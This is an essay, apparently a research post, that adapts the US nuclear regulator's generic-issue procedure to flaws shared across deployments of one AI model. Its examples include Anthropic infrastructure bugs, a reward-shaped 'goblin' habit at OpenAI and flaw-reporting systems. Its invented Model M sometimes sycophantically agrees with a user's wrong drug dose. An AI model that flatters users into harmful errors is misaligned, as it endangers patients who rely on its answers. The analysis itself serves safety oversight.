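# Applying nuclear generic-issue resolution to flaws shared across deployments of one AI model

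## Nuclear generic issues and the supply chain of an AI model

In United States nuclear regulation, a generic issue is a safety problem that may affect two or more of the facilities that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) oversees. The NRC licenses and inspects the country's civilian nuclear plants, and most of its work concerns one plant at a time. But plants with different owners in different states can share the same pipe layout or the same mistaken assumption about floods. Since the late 1970s, the agency has run a program for such problems. Anyone may propose an issue. NRC staff screen and assess it, the agency instructs the plants, and inspectors check that the plants carried out the instructions.

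Large AI models can have a similar problem. One company trains a model, and thousands of other organizations build it into their products. An undesirable behavior that comes from the model itself is a shared flaw. It can appear in all of those products, much as a weak valve design appears in every plant that bought the valve. Applying the nuclear procedure to a shared flaw means working out what each step would become: who would send the instructions, how the recipients could confirm a repair, and what changes when the company that trained the model can alter many products within hours. No published work appears to make this comparison for the whole procedure. The nuclear steps are documented practice, a few of the AI steps come from existing proposals, and most of the links between the two are inference.

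### Why the NRC has a program for shared problems

A case that predates the program illustrates what "generic" means. On October 25, 1972, someone sent an anonymous letter to the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, an expert panel that reviews reactor safety for the regulator. The letter listed 13 supposedly unresolved safety matters at two plants, Kewaunee and Prairie Island. One concerned steam pipes outside the containment building. If such a pipe broke, the escaping steam might disable equipment that operators need to shut the reactor down.

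Other plants could have the same problem. By December 13 the Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, had written to every utility with an operating plant or a pending application for an operating license, asking each to assess the same kind of break. In *Proposed Reply to Messrs. Nader and Abbotts* (1978), Edson Case, then acting head of the NRC's reactor office, described what followed. Licensees proposed remedies that ranged from barriers and pipe restraints to moving the equipment. Where the work would take a long time, the staff required extra pipe inspections as an interim measure until the lasting fix was in place. Designers of new plants received their own guidance in July 1973. By June 1978 the staff had issued a safety evaluation for every affected operating plant except one.

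The consumer advocates Ralph Nader and John Abbotts criticized the NRC over the same history. In a letter of June 1978, to which Case was drafting the reply, they pointed out that an anonymous correspondent, not the regulator's staff, had brought the problem to public attention. The NRC still had two related items open and did not expect to finish them before September 1979, nearly seven years after the anonymous letter. Nader and Abbotts also argued that if the NRC licensed a plant while an issue was open, it would later have to either exempt the plant or order it rebuilt. They therefore asked the agency to license no plant until it had resolved every significant generic issue relevant to that plant.

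Case recommended refusing. Case argued that the staff made an initial safety judgment on each new issue before putting it in the program, and that in most cases plant designs had enough margin for operation to continue during the study. This is a sound reason not to stop all licensing, but it is a weaker answer to the point about exemption and rebuilding. The label "generic" did make it easier to postpone things. During the licensing review of Three Mile Island Unit 2 in 1976, the advisory committee recommended further study of various possible accidents before the plant began commercial operation. NRC staff classed the recommendation as a generic issue, and the plant received its operating license two years later with the issue still open. The accident there in March 1979 was the outcome that critics of the practice had feared, though it does not prove that the study would have prevented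 it.

The program grew out of pressure in 1976. In February, according to Nader's column *Sen. Pastore's Dramatic Finale*, four engineers who had just resigned over reactor safety, three from General Electric and one from the NRC, were due to testify before Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy. In March the committee asked the reactor safeguards panel whether there was any limit on the number or type of safety issues that could stay unresolved before plants should have to curtail operation (Moeller, 1976, *Response to Questions Regarding ACRS Testimony*). On October 8, the five-member Commission at the head of the NRC directed its staff to draw up a plan for resolving generic issues, with schedules, priorities and staffing for each task. The timing suggests a link to the hearings, but no document directly ties them to the Commission's directive.

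Congress then made a version of this compulsory. In mid-December 1977, *Public Law 95-209* (1977) added Section 210 to the Energy Reorganization Act. The section required the Commission to develop a plan for specifying and analyzing "unresolved safety issues relating to nuclear reactors", to take whatever corrective action was necessary, and to report progress every year. The plan was due on January 1, 1978, less than three weeks later. The NRC could meet that deadline because its staff had already been at work for more than a year.

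The plan that NRC (1978) sent to Congress was broader than the law required. It listed 133 issues, including environmental questions, improvements to the licensing process and existing rules that might be needlessly strict. Case counted only about 40 tasks that concerned whether to raise safety requirements. Nader and Abbotts instead counted 113 issues in the two highest priority categories, which the NRC would not finish until 1985 at the pace it had planned for 1979.

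The NRC's *Generic Issues Program Current and Historical Procedures* records how the staff reorganized the program several times over the following decades. After Three Mile Island raised many new issues, the agency adopted a numerical method that weighed the risk a fix would remove against its cost, and sorted issues into high, medium, low and "drop". From 1983 to 1999 each issue went through six steps (identification, prioritization, resolution, imposition, implementation and verification), and the staff processed about 836 issues, or roughly fifty a year. In 1999 a screening and assessment process replaced the ranking.

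### Three stages, and a separate route for emergencies

The NRC's current procedure, Management Directive 6.4, *Generic Issues Program* (2015), has three stages, down from five in the previous version.

Screening is meant to take 9 to 18 months. A member of the public or an NRC employee submits a form. A project manager in the Office of Nuclear Regulatory Research reviews it and, at the same time, forwards it to the office that regulates that type of facility, which decides whether the problem is an immediate safety concern. If it is not, that office writes what the directive calls a justification for ongoing operation, which explains why the affected plants may keep running during the work. A review panel led by a senior executive then tests the proposal against seven criteria. A proposal that fails any of them leaves the program. Some of these get no further action, and others go to more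 research or another NRC program.

Assessment takes another one to three years. A team estimates how much the problem adds to risk, checks whether plants comply with existing rules, does a limited cost-benefit analysis, and proposes a regulatory response. If the panel and the research director agree that the NRC should act, the research office transfers the issue to the office that will carry out the response. The proposal formally becomes a generic issue, and receives a generic-issue number, only at this transfer. Until then, the NRC calls it a "proposed" generic issue, regardless of how many plants it affects.

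The last stage, regulatory office implementation, has a target of 5 to 10 years. The responsible office chooses and issues a rule, an order or a message to many licensees at once. Licensees do the required work, inspectors verify it, and the office closes the issue.

| Stage | Target duration | What ends it |
|---|---|---|
| Screening | 9–18 months | The proposal meets all seven criteria, or leaves the program |
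| Assessment | 1–3 years | Transfer to a regulatory office, or exit |
| Regulatory office implementation | 5–10 years | Licensees have acted and inspectors have verified the work |
| All three | about 7–14.5 years | |

These are planning targets, not records of how long past issues took. The NRC directive also breaks the last stage into typical maximum times. For a new rule, the staff may need up to 30 months for the technical basis, 3 for committee review and public comment, and 18 to finalize the text. Licensees then have up to 48 months to make the changes, and inspection takes up to 12. The total is 111 months, a little over nine years, and the work at the plants accounts for 43 percent of it. Licensees do not have to change anything during the first 51 months.

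A company can replace an AI model overnight, unlike a steam line, but faster replacement would shorten only the 48 months in which licensees do the work. It would not shorten the months spent working out what the problem is, how much it matters and what to require. For a generic letter, which the NRC can send without writing a rule, the same preparatory steps are limited to about 18 months, and under the directive, separate periods for implementation and inspection may not apply.

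The NRC handles urgent problems outside the generic issues program. When the regulatory office finds an immediate safety concern, it removes the proposal from the program and handles it under its own emergency procedures, and the submitter receives a memorandum saying so. Under the earlier program, immediate action generally took the form of a bulletin or an order. Case gave an example from 1975, when a wear problem in the fuel channels of boiling water reactors led the regulator to make those reactors run at reduced power. The process that can take up to 14.5 years is for problems that the NRC has already judged tolerable for the time being, so it is the wrong process to compare with a developer's overnight update.

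### An empty list in 2026

The program currently has little work on record. The NRC's *Semiannual Status Report on the Licensing Activities and Regulatory Duties* reported no generic issues for April to September 2025. The agency's web page *Generic Issues in Regulatory Office Implementation*, last updated on August 27, 2026, also lists none. There were three as recently as March 2018, according to *Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Safety Dashbored* (Lochbaum, 2018). One of them, number 204, concerned the risk that dams upstream of nuclear plants could fail, flooding the sites and disabling emergency systems.

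American reactors may still share safety problems even when the list is empty. One of the seven criteria excludes any issue that another NRC program is handling, and under the directive, staff are to send issues to rulemaking, orders or other channels where those fit better. The director of a regulatory office can also remove an issue from the program at any time. A proposal counts as a generic issue only after the first two stages, so the list can be empty while proposals are still in screening or assessment. A mature fleet of reactors may also produce fewer unexpected problems than it did in 1980. The published reports do not show how much each of these factors explains, so the length of the list is a poor measure of how many shared problems exist. The same caution would apply to any public register of AI flaws.

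It is less clear whether Management Directive 6.4 still stands in every detail. No later revision or withdrawal has been found, but the agency has changed. The NRC's reorganization, outlined in *Changes Ahead* (April 2026), keeps the Office of Nuclear Regulatory Research, which runs the generic issues program. It moves the programs of the security and incident response office, to which the directive assigns several tasks, into the reactor office, and it puts reactor inspectors under a new chief inspector. The agency completed the reorganization on June 15, according to its *Status Report on the Licensing Activities and Regulatory Duties* (2026). That report covers April to June 2026 and has no section on generic issues, but it belongs to a different series from the semiannual reports, so little can be inferred from the omission. The safest reading is that the three stages remain the NRC's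 stated procedure and that some of the offices involved have new names or duties.

### How an AI model reaches the people who use it

A language model is stored as a very large file of numbers called weights. Training adjusts these weights until the model produces useful text. The developer is the organization that trains the model and can change its weights.

A deployer, meaning an organization that builds the model into a product or process, usually adds a system prompt, which is a set of standing instructions sent to the model before every conversation, for example that it is assisting pharmacists and should answer briefly. Many deployers also add filters, which are separate programs that block or alter certain questions or answers. What a user sees depends on the model's weights, the prompt and the filters together. Two deployers with identical weights can therefore observe different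 behavior, and a filter in one product can hide a flaw that is visible in another. This is one reason it takes some work to establish that a flaw is shared.

Deployers get access to a model in several ways, and the differences decide who is able to repair what.

Many deployers send their requests over the internet to the developer's own servers. Each request names a model, using either a floating alias or a pinned version. A floating alias is a general name that the developer can point to a newer version at any time, so a deployer's product can start running on different weights without any action by the deployer. A pinned version is a fixed, dated version that the deployer keeps calling until the developer withdraws it. Both choices are reasonable. A deployer that has spent months testing its product has good reason to pin, because an update can break behavior that it relies on, but its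 product then keeps the pinned version's flaws. A deployer that uses a floating alias receives every repair automatically, along with any new problems the repair brings.

Other deployers use the model through a host, a company (often a cloud provider) that runs it on its own machines. The developer can supply a corrected version, but when the host's customers receive it depends on the host and its contract with the developer. The developer may not know who those customers are.

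Finally, some organizations run their own copy of the weights, which the developer has either published or licensed to them. The developer cannot control such a copy remotely, and the organization can change it. It can fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller, specialized set of examples, or compress it, which means storing the weights less precisely so that the model runs on cheaper hardware. One can also train a separate model to imitate the original's outputs. Each of these methods produces a derived model, and only testing can establish whether it has inherited a given flaw from the original.

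### Which nuclear roles have an AI counterpart

The table pairs nuclear concepts with AI ones by analogy. The pairings are inferences, and neither the NRC nor any AI company uses them.

| Nuclear side | Closest AI counterpart | Where the match fails |
|---|---|---|
| Plant | One deployment: a model at work inside one deployer's product | A deployer can create or end a deployment in an afternoon |
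| Licensee, the company that holds the plant's license | Deployer | Deployers generally need no license to use a model, and most cannot alter its weights |
| Vendor, the company that designed the reactor | Developer | A vendor cannot rebuild an operating plant from a distance; a developer can replace the model behind a floating alias |
| Regulator (the NRC) | No single counterpart | No one body licenses deployments, orders changes to them and inspects the result |
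| None | Host | A third party runs the model and influences which versions customers can call |
| None | Derived model | Anyone with the weights can produce altered descendants, and no one has to list them |

The licensee's row obscures the most awkward difference, which is that the party responsible for an AI system often cannot repair it. In nuclear regulation, the company that answers for the plant can also fix it. The NRC sends its requirement to the licensee, the licensee makes the change, such as moving a pipe, and an inspector checks the work. A hospital that uses a model may have to answer for the advice its patients receive, but the developer has to make any repair to the weights, and the hospital can only adjust its prompt, add a filter or stop using the product.

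Warning operators about a shared flaw also requires knowing who they are. The NRC has a complete list of its plants because none may operate without a license. Probably no one has such a list for the deployments of a widely used model. The developer knows its direct customers, each host knows its own, and if the weights are public, nobody can count the copies.

### What researchers have taken from nuclear regulation

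Comparisons between AI and nuclear technology are common, but most concern nuclear weapons and treaties. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw on nuclear history for lessons about AI. They fall into four areas: the early governance of a transformative technology, international security, international institutions, and domestic safety regulation. Domestic safety regulation is the newest area and the only one that deals with the kind of oversight the NRC exercises over power plants.

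Hatz reports proposals in that area for several parts of a regulator's work. Wasil, Clymer and colleagues would have developers show in advance that their activities keep certain risks below fixed thresholds, a principle taken from nuclear safety. Several other works favor a single outside body with a clear mandate for audits or incident response. Stein and colleagues would have private auditors examine governance and security under public supervision, and would reserve safety-critical tests of models for a public body. Trout draws on nuclear liability law, which channels responsibility for an accident to the plant operator and requires insurance. Ortega studies incident reporting in nuclear power and aviation, and suggests that AI developers settle beforehand which events they must report.

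Ortega's subject is the closest to generic issues, because a reporting system can reveal that several sites have the same problem. But an incident report only begins the NRC procedure, and none of the lessons in the review follows a shared problem from the first report to an inspector's confirmation that every site has fixed it. Hatz calls this group of papers "quite optimistic" about adapting proven frameworks. That optimism is based on precedent, and the review describes no trial of these frameworks on an AI developer.

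There are several common objections to the analogy. AI is software that is hard to detect and inspect, and it develops quickly and unpredictably. Private companies lead its development, whereas governments controlled nuclear technology in its early years. There is no consensus about AI's risks like the one that followed the shock of Hiroshima. AI is also a general-purpose technology with uses across the economy, while nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military device.

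These objections are not equally strong when applied to a procedure for power plants. The contrast with weapons is largely irrelevant, since commercial reactors are civilian machines that private companies often own. The point about general purpose still matters, but for a different reason. Reactors all do roughly the same job, so the NRC could rank its issues on common scales such as the yearly chance of a core melt. A single flaw in a language model may be harmless in a game and dangerous in a clinic, and no equivalent scale exists for combining the two. The objection about speed is also serious, because a developer may retire several generations of a model in the time that the NRC allows for one issue. Hatz takes another serious difficulty from Sastry and colleagues, who were writing about controls on computer chips. A developer can release trained weights to hundreds of other companies,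 each of which can then modify its copy, and this has no direct nuclear parallel.

Hatz replies to the critics that an analogy can be useful without close similarity, because it can supply precise concepts and because discovering that a nuclear arrangement would fail for AI is itself a finding. This is a fair defense of comparison. In the same way, the NRC procedure is most useful here as a list of tasks that somebody has to do when many sites share a problem. Hatz's argument does not support the stronger claim that AI needs its own NRC.

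### Model M

All the calculations that follow use Model M, a fictitious language model whose figures are all invented.

Its developer has 3,000 deployers:

| How the deployer gets the model | Deployers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's servers, floating alias | 1,400 | 47% |
| Developer's servers, pinned version | 600 | 20% |
| Cloud host | 700 | 23% |
| Own copy of the weights, many of them fine-tuned | 300 | 10% |

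Model M has one shared flaw. When a user confidently states a wrong dose for a drug, the model usually corrects the error, but in 1 of every 2,000 such conversations it agrees. This is an example of what researchers call sycophancy, a general tendency to go along with the user. The rate applies only to conversations in which a user states a wrong dose, which might happen every day at a pharmacy chain but never at a tutoring service.

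If the developer trains a corrected version tonight, by morning it can move the 1,400 deployers on the floating alias, fewer than half of the total. The 600 on the pinned version keep the flaw until they switch or the developer withdraws that version. The 700 that use cloud hosts must wait for those companies, which did not train the model, to update it. The remaining 300 must install the new weights themselves, and those that have fine-tuned their copies must also repeat the fine-tuning or find another way to remove the flaw.

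## Finding a flaw and showing that deployments share it

Anyone may propose a generic issue, but the NRC does not normally process proposals from people who need confidentiality. The anonymous author of the 1972 letter about steam pipes would probably have to use another channel today. People outside the program identify most problems, and program staff will help them with a proposal if asked.

Before the review panel meets, the project manager drafts a detailed definition of the problem and checks the issue against the seven criteria. The panel, which includes technical experts, then applies the criteria in more depth. The criteria still apply after screening, so an issue that stops meeting any one of them leaves the program, even at a late stage.

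### The seven criteria applied to Model M

Model M's dosing flaw appears in 1 of every 2,000 conversations where a user states a wrong dose. The NRC wrote its criteria for nuclear facilities, and applying them to this flaw by analogy gives mixed results.

| NRC criterion | Model M's dosing flaw |
|---|---|
| It affects public health and safety, security or the environment | Yes, on health |
| It applies to two or more facilities or licensees | Yes, once tests find it in two deployments |
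| No other regulatory program or existing rule is dealing with it | Hard to establish; the answer may differ between deployers |
| New or revised regulation, policy or guidance can resolve it | Only indirectly, since the developer has to retrain the model |
| Staff can determine its significance in a timely manner, without long-term study or experiments | The rate, yes; the harm, perhaps not |
| It is "well defined, discrete, and technical" | Only after someone has drawn its boundary |
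| Resolving it may involve review, analysis or action by the affected licensees | Yes, although deployers cannot alter most copies of the weights |

The requirement that an issue affect two or more facilities carries over most easily, but it may be too easy to meet. Any flaw in Model M's weights could reach 3,000 deployers, so the requirement would exclude little except faults that turn out to be specific to one product. It is still worth keeping, because someone would have to produce evidence from a second deployment before calling a flaw shared.

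The NRC can easily check whether other regulatory programs cover an issue because it runs most of those programs itself. Model M's deployers include a pharmacy chain and a tutoring service, which probably answer to different regulators or, for this purpose, to none. Existing rules are therefore likely to cover only some deployments, a case the NRC criterion does not address.

The criterion about regulation assumes there is a regulator. The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of NRC's Screening and Assessment of Proposed Generic Issues* (2019) contains a slightly wider definition of a generic issue, which also allows for resolution through voluntary industry initiatives. That definition fits AI better because a developer can repair a model without a rule change.

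Timely significance depends partly on how often the flaw occurs. To have a 95 percent chance of seeing Model M's flaw even once, a tester needs about 6,000 conversations in which the user states a wrong dose. Estimating the rate to within about 20 percent either way takes roughly 192,000, enough to produce 96 failures. A developer can generate that many automatically, so the rate is much easier to measure than most quantities in reactor safety. But the harm also depends on how often people at each deployment state a wrong dose and whether they act on the reply, and a laboratory test of the model cannot measure either. The NRC criteria allow qualitative factors where a problem's risk is hard to assess numerically, and an AI panel would probably need to use them often.

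The hardest criterion to carry over is that an issue be "well defined, discrete, and technical". A valve is a distinct part, but when a model agrees with a wrong drug dose, a panel could define the flaw as that specific error or as sycophancy in general. With the narrow definition, the developer might train the model to stop agreeing with wrong doses while it went on agreeing with wrong voltages. With a broad definition, such as "the model is too agreeable", nobody could say when the issue was resolved. Strict screening would therefore reject broad tendencies of this kind, which are the flaws most likely to appear in many different products.

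A workable compromise is to define the flaw by a test that specifies a set of inputs, the unwanted response, and how often it occurs. The NRC procedure allows this because the project manager drafts the scope, and the panel can later widen it or split off a related problem as a separate issue. The dosing flaw could enter as a discrete issue, and the panel could later consider widening the scope to include agreement about voltages.

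### How long the first check takes

Even with few proposals and established criteria, the NRC has struggled to make the first check promptly. The Inspector General's auditors examined the six proposals the agency received between October 2014 and January 2018. An office instruction set a two-month target for initial screening. Staff met it for three proposals, in 11, 27 and 55 days, and missed it for the other three, which took 140, 147 and 198 days. The auditors blamed inconsistent guidance, because the management directive called only for a "prompt" review and not for the two-month target. The program's website also lacked at least one required document for three of the six proposals. One of the missing documents was the memorandum on whether a proposal raised an immediate safety concern.

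Five of the six proposals failed the criteria. Judging by the dates in the audit, closing them took between 27 days and about 17 months, all within the 18 months that the NRC allows for the whole screening stage. These cases show that a regulator can spend more than a year deciding that a problem belongs elsewhere, but six are too few to establish a normal delay.

The surviving proposal concerned explosive electrical faults in components that contain aluminum. The NRC received it in May 2016, and in October 2018 the auditors watched a laboratory in Pennsylvania test such faults as part of the assessment. Yet one of the criteria excludes problems that need long-term study or experimental research to establish their significance, so the NRC evidently uses judgment about how much experiment is too much. An AI panel could reasonably do the same, particularly since experiments on a model take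 days rather than the years needed for electrical equipment.

The NRC received about two proposals a year in this period, but a scheme for AI flaws could receive far more. Rumman Chowdhury, the founder of the AI evaluation company Humane Intelligence PBC, warned in comments that traeai republished that such schemes may face a flood of reports, many of them not serious. A panel of senior experts cannot read thousands of reports, so most of the screening would have to happen at the first check, where the NRC's delays arose.

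### Where people report AI flaws now

People who find AI flaws have no equivalent of the NRC's single form. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 prominent reporting systems and, between June and August 2025, consulted 49 experts from 32 organizations, including AI developers, security researchers and incident databases. Four of the 12 systems accept reports only about their operator's own products. The others, which include government agencies, security coordinators and public databases, accept reports about any AI system. The forms have between 7 and 53 fields. Three of the 12 allow anonymous reports, and eight have arrangements for coordinating with other organizations.

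The most serious gap for anyone trying to show that a flaw is shared is in how reporters identify the model. Developers told the researchers that they need to know the model, its version, how the user reached it and the user's location. Anthropic's Claude, for example, comes in several families, versions and modes, and people reach it through a website, directly from software, or inside other companies' products. Most forms record only the model's name, or leave the rest to an open text box. Ten reports about "Model M" might therefore describe one flaw in the weights or ten unrelated faults in ten products, and the forms would not contain enough information to tell which.

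Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that AI developers publish the flaw reports they receive or share them with competitors, even where several models could plausibly have the same weakness. Lauren McIlvenny, who directs threat analysis at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, says in *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* that a person who spots a problem in one system is not looking across all the other companies that might have it. In nuclear regulation, the NRC looks across companies for shared problems. An AI developer can do this for its own customers, but it has commercial reasons not to do it for other developers' customers.

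Participants at a 2024 workshop on outside evaluation of AI called for standard flaw reports, disclosure programs at developers and shared infrastructure. *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025), from Stanford CRFM, a research center on large models, set out a form for such reports. For a flaw in a model's outputs, it recommended statistics on how often the undesirable output appears in response to relevant prompts, partly to help identify flaws that transfer from one system to another. Such a rate is better evidence than a screenshot of Model M agreeing with a wrong dose once, because someone else can try to reproduce the rate on another deployment.

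FLARE-AI, the reporting system that Longpre and colleagues built, is the successor to that proposal. A reporter first answers three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intent could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If the third answer is yes, the system directs the reporter to the proper authorities and does not accept the material. The first two answers determine which further questions appear. Six fields are compulsory, and a reporter can fill in up to 30. The system then produces a file that other organizations' software can read. When the reporter names a model, the system suggests sending the file to the model's developer and to suitable security bodies and incident databases, and the reporter chooses among them.

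This design makes reporting much easier, but it only partly solves the identification problem. Statistics on how often a flaw occurs are optional. Longpre and colleagues' sample report lists the system as "OpenAI (ChatGPT, API, Playground)" and the version as "GPT-3.5-Turbo". That entry combines three access routes and omits a dated version, so a developer would still have to ask the reporter where they saw the problem.

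FLARE-AI also does not store reports centrally by default, which protects reporters and gives attackers less to steal. But this means the system cannot detect when fifty people describe the same flaw in different words. Security researchers suggested using software to detect reports with similar meanings, in order to reduce clutter. The same technique could help find shared flaws if some recipient saw enough of the reports to compare them.

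That recipient might be the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon, which helps software companies coordinate their response to security weaknesses. FLARE-AI can send reports to the center's VINCE platform, where staff review them and, if warranted, contact other affected companies. This is the closest existing arrangement to the NRC's check for whether a second facility has the problem. However, the center's experience is mainly with security, and Model M's tendency to agree with a pharmacist's mistake involves no attacker.

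Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) announced the system on July 1, 2026, in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, when it was still a demonstration. Only a few organizations had agreed to receive reports directly, and work on the remaining connections was continuing. The announcement gives no count of reports filed or flaws repaired, and Longpre and colleagues leave the effect on reporting rates to future research. They have, however, tested whether people can use the form. Security researchers filed reports on flaws they had found earlier, and the team revised confusing terms and added "unknown" as an answer.

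Congress is considering a national database of AI flaws. In June 2026, three members of the House introduced the *AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* (2026), which went to the Committee on Science, Space, and Technology. Representative Deborah Ross's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9333* (2026) would direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to support voluntary reporting and to create or adapt such a database. In *Ross, Hurd, Beyer Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Strengthen AI Security*, her office cites NIST's existing database of software vulnerabilities as the precedent.

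The amendment defines a flaw as conditions or behaviors that allow the violation of "an explicit or implicit policy" on safety, security or other undesirable effects, regardless of whether anyone intended or suffered harm. Longpre and colleagues use nearly the same definition. Both definitions are far broader than the NRC's "well defined, discrete, and technical". That breadth is sensible for intake, because a member of the public should not have to establish the boundary of a flaw before reporting it. But somebody would still have to decide, as the NRC's panel does, which entries describe the same problem.

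### Finding the faulty layer

A bad answer from a product could come from the model's weights, the software that runs the model, the system prompt, or the product's own code. Only a flaw in the weights is a shared flaw in the sense used here. Who has to make the repair depends on where the flaw is. For example, retraining Model M would not help a deployer whose own software deletes half of each conversation.

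To help separate the layers, testers can send the same inputs through several access routes, change one layer while holding the others fixed, and compare how often the failure occurs. They have to compare rates, not individual answers, because a model's output is usually partly random and may differ when the same question is repeated. The following guide is an inference from how these systems work and from the cases below, not a published standard.

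| What testers see with identical inputs and settings | Likely location |
|---|---|
| Similar rates on the developer's servers, on a cloud host and on an unaltered private copy | The weights |
| A high rate on one route and almost none on the others | The software or hardware on that route |
| Failure on every route, but only with one system prompt | The prompt, or the model's reaction to it |
| Failure in the finished product, but not when testers send the same full input straight to the model | The product's own code or settings |

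For Model M, a team might start with 6,000 wrong-dose conversations on the pinned version, with no system prompt and no filter. If the flaw appears, the team repeats the test through a cloud host and on a private copy that nobody has fine-tuned. It then adds the pharmacy chain's prompt and finally tests the chain's finished product. Comparing rates takes more work than detecting the flaw. The team needs about 94,000 conversations on each of two routes to have an 80 percent chance of distinguishing a rate of 1 in 2,000 on one from 1 in 4,000 on the other, at the usual 5 percent significance level. The team also has to establish separately that each route runs the same version.

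Few people can perform every step. An outside researcher can change the prompt and the route, but only the developer or a host can change the software that runs a closed model.

In the best-documented example, the fault lay in the systems that run the model, not in its weights. Users began complaining about Claude's answers in early August 2025. In September, Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* traced the decline in quality to three overlapping bugs in those systems.

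The first bug sent some requests for the model Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. It began on August 5 and at first affected 0.8 percent of the model's requests. On August 29 a routine change in how Anthropic distributed traffic made it much worse, and in the worst hour, on August 31, it affected 16 percent. The peak was only 0.18 percent on Amazon Bedrock, a cloud host, and below 0.0004 percent on Google's Vertex AI, another host. One would expect a fault outside the weights to affect the same model at different rates on different routes. These figures are for misdirected requests, not bad answers. Anthropic could calculate them only because it had the server records, whereas a deployer would have seen only a vague decline in quality.

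Two deployers on the same route could even have disagreed about whether there was a problem. Once a server of the wrong type had handled a user's request, it was likely to handle the follow-up requests too, so some users had a run of poor answers while others had none. About 30 percent of users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message go to the wrong type of server.

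The second bug came from a configuration error on one type of chip. It occasionally produced Thai or Chinese characters in answers to English questions, or obvious errors in code. The third came from a compiler, the software that translates a program into instructions for the chip, and sometimes caused the system to discard the most probable next word. Neither affected the outside hosts. The compiler bug was particularly hard to reproduce because its behavior changed with which operations ran before or after it and whether engineers had debugging tools on. Anthropic confirmed it on Claude Haiku 3.5 and could not reproduce it on Sonnet 4, but reversed the change on both as a precaution.

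Anthropic's usual tests missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy controls also limited which conversations engineers could read. The company knew that complaints were rising but had no clear way to connect them to particular changes. The search might have been much shorter if each complaint had recorded the model version and access route, because the concentration on Anthropic's own servers would have been visible early.

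In a second case, in 2026, the cause was one layer further out, in the products built on the model. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* described three changes to Claude Code and two related products. Developers who called the model directly were unaffected, which suggested that the weights were not the cause. On March 4, Anthropic reduced the default amount of reasoning the model does before answering. On March 26, it made a change meant to clear old reasoning once from a conversation that had been idle for an hour. The change instead cleared reasoning at every turn after that, so the model seemed forgetful. On April 16, the company added a line to the system prompt that limited the length of the model's messages. It had reversed or repaired all three changes by April 20.

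Anthropic found the effect of the third change by removing individual lines from the system prompt and running a broader set of tests than it had used before release. One test showed a 3 percent drop in performance for both Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Finding the same drop in two different models is good evidence that the prompt was responsible. But the prompt and model layers were not entirely separate. Anthropic had added the line because Opus 4.7 tends to be wordy, and the line lowered performance in combination with other changes to the prompt, so a nuclear panel looking for a discrete technical issue would have found this one awkward to classify.

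Stella Laurenzo, an outside user, independently documented the decline by analyzing 6,852 Claude Code session files containing 234,760 tool calls, the steps in which the model runs a command or edits a file. She found that the model was doing less research before editing. InfoQ (2026) judged that the symptoms she reported closely matched the faults Anthropic later described, although the company did not confirm every claim. A single deployer's records like these can show that behavior changed and roughly when, but only Anthropic could make the comparisons needed to assign the change to a layer. Even Anthropic had trouble at first, because many of its staff used a different build from its customers, and an unrelated experiment hid the reasoning bug in most of their sessions.

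### Flaws in derived models

A flaw in a model's weights can remain in derived models after the original is retired, and it may appear in them at a different rate. Longpre and colleagues leave flaws that spread through fine-tuning and shared training data to future work on FLARE-AI, so a report sent through the system today would not reach the owners of derived models just because their models share an ancestor.

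An episode at OpenAI shows how a trait can spread through training. From GPT-5.1 onward, the company's models mentioned goblins and similar creatures in unrelated answers. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* traced the habit to training for a "Nerdy" personality that users could select for ChatGPT. The reward signal, a score used in training to reinforce some answers over others, had favored metaphors involving creatures. Mentions of "goblin" rose 175 percent after GPT-5.1 launched, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*. The Nerdy personality accounted for 2.5 percent of responses but 66.7 percent of goblin mentions.

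Those two percentages imply that a Nerdy response contained, on average, about 78 times as many mentions of goblins as any other response. A third of the mentions still came from the other 97.5 percent of responses, where that setting was off. Anyone using the guide above would have suspected the personality setting and might have stopped before finding them. Gizmodo's *The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us* quotes OpenAI's conclusion that later training can spread a rewarded habit, especially when developers reuse a model's outputs as training examples. A high rate in one product can therefore occur even when the fault is in the weights, so testers should also look for a low but unusual rate everywhere else.

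The fondness for goblins then passed to a newer model, GPT-5.5, which had begun training before OpenAI found the cause. In March 2026, OpenAI retired the personality, removed the reward signal and filtered creature words out of its training data. This happened inside one company, which controlled both the data and the training and had many employees reporting the problem. The case is good evidence that a trait can pass between generations through reused outputs. It is much weaker evidence about what happens when a deployer fine-tunes its own copy for a narrow task, because OpenAI did not test that or report a rate for it.

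Model M's flaw would be harder to remove this way. A developer can search training data for the word "goblin", but no single word marks an answer that wrongly agrees about a dose. Suppose another company trains a model on 100,000 of Model M's replies to users who stated wrong doses. About 50 of those replies will endorse the error, and they will look like ordinary, polite answers. The company would have to test the new model to find out whether 50 examples in 100,000 are enough to teach it the habit.

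Testing every derived model would take 1.8 million conversations if all 300 deployers with private copies of Model M ran the 6,000-conversation test. The developer could not run the tests for them without access to their copies. Finding no failures would not rule out the flaw, because fine-tuning may reduce a flaw without removing it. If fine-tuning had cut the rate to 1 in 20,000, the same test would detect the flaw only about a quarter of the time.

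When a facility might have a problem but falls outside the scope of a proposed issue, the NRC requires the project manager to document the reason for excluding it. An AI version of this rule would presume that every known descendant of Model M has the dosing flaw until its owner produces test results showing otherwise. This cautious presumption would sometimes be wrong, particularly for a copy that its owner has retrained heavily. It gives the work to the only people who can run the test, but it cannot cover descendants that nobody has disclosed.

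## Judging how urgent a shared flaw is

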